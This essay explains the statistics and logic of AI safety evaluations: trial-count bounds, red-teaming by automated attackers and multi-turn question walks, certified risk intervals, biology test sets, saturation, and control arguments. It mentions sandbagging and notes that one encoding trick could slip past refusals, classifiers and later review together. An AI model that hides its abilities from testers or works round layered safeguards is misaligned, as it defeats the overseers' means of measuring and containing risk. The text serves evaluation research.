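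Goemans and colleagues suggest countering sandbagging by fine-tuning the model on solved examples, which should bring out most hidden ability. They accept that this can fail if the examples are poor. An attacker with better examples, such as a government with a private collection of software flaws, may also get more out of the model than the testers did.

### What a clean run of tests establishes

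Premise 3 rests on a finite number of trials. Suppose that a model gives dangerous help in a fraction p of conversations. The chance that n independent test conversations are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials the bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about one in 1,000. To support a bound of one in a million, a developer would need three million clean trials.

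The 95% confidence level describes how often the method gives a correct bound. A model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would show no failures in 3,000 trials about one time in 20. If a developer tests 20 such versions and releases the one that showed no failures, that result is little evidence that its failure rate is any lower.

The trials must also be independent draws. Suppose the testers run 30 prompts 100 times each. If each prompt either always elicits dangerous help or never does, the 3,000 trials count as only 30 independent trials, and the bound on the share of dangerous prompts is about 10%.

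A low rate of dangerous help per conversation can still mean a lot of harm. A service with a million conversations a day and a rate of one in 1,000 would give dangerous help 1,000 times a day. One persistent user can also keep asking until the model gives a harmful answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that many evaluations miss this risk because they test only "greedy" output, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. It reports that greedy tests understate the risk by a wider margin for more capable models.

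### When an attacker chooses the prompts

The 3/n bound holds only for the distribution the testers sampled. If one prompt in a million gets dangerous help, a random sample of 3,000 will almost certainly miss such prompts, and the bound will still hold for ordinary users. But attackers look for these rare prompts, just as they look for errors in a world model.

More samples from the same distribution give a better estimate of an average over prompts, but they do not establish that the model can't do X, because that is a claim about every elicitation attempt within the budget.

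The testers could sample attackers instead of prompts. If 3,000 independently chosen attackers each spend a day trying and all fail, probably fewer than one in 1,000 attackers of that kind would succeed in a day. That inference is valid, but the experiment would be very expensive, and real attackers might be more skilled than the recruits. Real attackers also share their methods, so one success can quickly lead to thousands more.

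Automated attackers are cheaper. OpenAI tested Astra against programs that adjust their strategy to its answers over several turns. For a budget of n attempts, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. This produces a curve of worst-case performance against the attacker's budget, which is much closer to the budgeted definition of capability than an average is. OpenAI also used attackers that were not used in training, so Astra could not simply have learned to resist them. The curve still describes only the attackers tested, and a better one could lower it.

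### Certifying a distribution of conversations

Some researchers have turned this kind of sampling into formal certificates. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, specify a distribution D over whole conversations and certify an interval for one probability:

ℓ ≤ Pr(the model gives a catastrophic answer in a conversation drawn from D) ≤ u

They construct D separately for each of 68 harmful requests, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime:

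1. Language models write milder questions about people and books connected with the request, and the researchers keep 100 of them. For a request about explosives, one question might be about Alfred Nobel's main contribution to history.
2. A program links two questions if their meanings are similar but not almost identical. The result is a graph with questions as its points.
3. The program draws a conversation by walking at random along the links without repeating a question.
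4. The tested model answers each question in turn, and another model, GPT-4o, judges whether an answer is catastrophic.

After 50 conversations, the researchers compute a 95% confidence interval using the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to estimate a probability from a count of successes. They repeat this for other distributions. In one, the walk must end at a question close to the original request. In another, the program picks questions at random and puts a jailbreak prompt in front of some of them. The table gives the median intervals for cybercrime.

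| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreaks | Walks that end near the harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0% to 7.1% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8% to 20.5% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6% to 31.4% | 30.9% to 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1% to 93.5% | 54.3% to 81.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse on the walks than on the jailbreaks, and DeepSeek-R1 did somewhat better, so neither column gives a model's overall risk. An attacker would use whichever method works best on the target, or one that nobody has tested.

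The lower ends of the intervals are the most useful. If DeepSeek-R1 gives a catastrophic answer in at least 72% of these conversations, it is clearly unsafe against this method, and further testing would not change that. The upper ends are much less informative. Nova Premier's interval of 0% to 7.1% is what the calculation gives when all 50 conversations are harmless. (For n harmless conversations, the upper end is about 3.7/n, not 3/n, because a two-sided interval allows for errors in both directions.) To get the upper end below one in 1,000, the researchers would need about 3,700 harmless conversations for each request, or about 250,000 for all 68.

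The certificates revealed risks that simpler tests missed. For DeepSeek-R1, the certified lower bound exceeded the failure rate on single questions by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 cybercrime specifications, but it exceeded the failure rate on fixed sequences of five questions by that margin in only 22.

An answer counts as "catastrophic" here if GPT-4o judged it to be, so the property is a learned predicate. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the judge's mistakes. It also doesn't measure uplift, because it has no baseline.

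*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for writing specifications of this kind. A typical specification requires a model's answers to a given distribution of harmful prompts to be safe with probability at least 0.99. The language ensures that the prompts are drawn independently, which is easy to get wrong in an improvised script. It also puts the distribution in one place, where a reader can see what the certificate covers.

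Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed language models, since proofs about the weights don't scale and outsiders can't see the weights of commercial models. Their argument seems right about what a large model will write, but it is too strong for deployed systems as a whole, because a developer can still prove narrower properties of the software around the model, such as which tools the model may call.

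Later work tries to bound the worst case instead of the average. Multiplying the bounds for each turn gives a weak guarantee for a long conversation, as it did for errors in a world model. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) gets tighter bounds by sorting the states of a conversation into groups. It bounds the chance of staying safe within each group and when moving between groups, then looks for the worst path through them. The resulting bound covers an attacker who chooses the path, as long as the groups include every state the attacker might reach.

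### What biology question sets measure

A test can have thousands of independent trials and still measure the wrong thing. To test for biological weapons capabilities, developers rely heavily on question sets. One of the best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks how to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a language model, notes that VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out a complete attack. Of its 279 questions, 172 need images, so the report's text-only score covers only the other 107. The report also uses a Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, with questions about pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential as weapons.

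Such tests cover only a few steps in the process that Peppin and colleagues describe, from an attacker's first idea to the release of an organism. VCT is mostly relevant to the laboratory stages, and even there it tests advice rather than hands-on work.

The logic of these tests is lopsided. If a model must have certain knowledge in order to help with an attack, then:

dangerous(m) → passes(m)

A model that fails is therefore not dangerous in this way, but a model that passes may or may not be. Similarly, a driving theory test can show that someone isn't ready to drive, but not that they are. The conclusion about failing models holds only if every model that is dangerous in this way would pass. A model that can't interpret photographs would do badly on VCT's image questions, but it might still help an attacker who describes the experiment in words.

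For a few years, developers relied largely on models failing the tests to argue that they were safe, but then the models began to pass. Anthropic reported in 2025 that within a year Claude had gone from below the level of world-class experts on VCT to comfortably above it, although the experts answered questions in their own specialities. A developer whose model passes has two main options. It can make a harder test and hope that the model fails it, or it can argue that the remaining links of the chain will stop an attacker.

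The second option is to argue from the attacker's inability instead of the model's. In 2024 Peppin and colleagues cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide had the necessary skills and access to materials. Anthropic has responded to this kind of argument by saying that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and easily available equipment have made materials less of an obstacle. Neither point is about the model, so testing the model cannot settle the disagreement. The randomised laboratory trials come closer, but they are too small and too old to settle it.

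Tests also *saturate*, meaning models score so well that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test of how well a model can run an online influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people.

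That is a fair description of the evidence, but if developers treat a low score as reassuring and a high score as inconclusive, no score can show that the model is dangerous. A developer can avoid this by announcing in advance what it will do if the model scores high.

Saturation causes a different problem for tests of safeguards, where a high score is good. The remaining failures are rare, so they take many trials to measure, but an attacker needs to find only one. OpenAI reports that Astra resists 99.99% of attempts to override its instructions in one set of tests, and OpenAI has dropped two older tests because recent models saturate them. By the 3/n rule, confirming a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

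### From "it can't" to "we can stop it"

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, show that the inability argument is becoming harder to make at one capability threshold after another. At the end of 2024, Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available evidence showed no immediate risk from language models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with a basic scientific background to develop weapons.

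By 2026 Anthropic had stopped arguing that its best models lacked this ability. In July it said that it treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons, and in September it judged that Mythos 5.1 has them. It still argues that its models fall short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. It judges, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of such weapons.

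Some of the newer arguments are comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Similarly, Anthropic assessed that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. The form of the argument is:

acceptable(old), risk(new) ≤ risk(old) ⊢ acceptable(new)

This argument is valid, and comparing two models is easier than judging whether one could cause a catastrophe. But the conclusion depends on the judgement about the older model, and if that was wrong, each later comparison repeats the mistake. The argument also doesn't apply to a model that is more capable than all its predecessors.

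Not everyone trusts the remaining judgements. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but wrote that the company's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. According to hugobowne's *Section 2*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, the company now puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall assessments of risk. An overall assessment may well be more honest than a forced yes or no, but it is even further from a predicate that a verifier could check.

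In cybersecurity, OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and designated Astra as Critical, its highest threshold, in September. Its case for releasing Astra therefore has to rest on layers of protection rather than on inability. OpenAI trains the model to refuse, uses classifiers to block dangerous exchanges, and relies on later analysis to detect and disrupt misuse. Goemans and colleagues call this a *control* argument, meaning that the system can't do the harmful thing with its safeguards in place.

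A control argument needs evidence about attackers who choose their inputs, and sampling is weakest at providing it. Suppose a system has three layers of defense (refusals, classifiers and later analysis) and each misses one attack in 100. If the misses are independent, only one attack in a million gets through all three. But a single trick, such as writing the request in an obscure code, might defeat all three for the same reason. Against an attacker who finds such a trick, the three layers protect little better than one, and testing each layer separately would not reveal this shared weakness.
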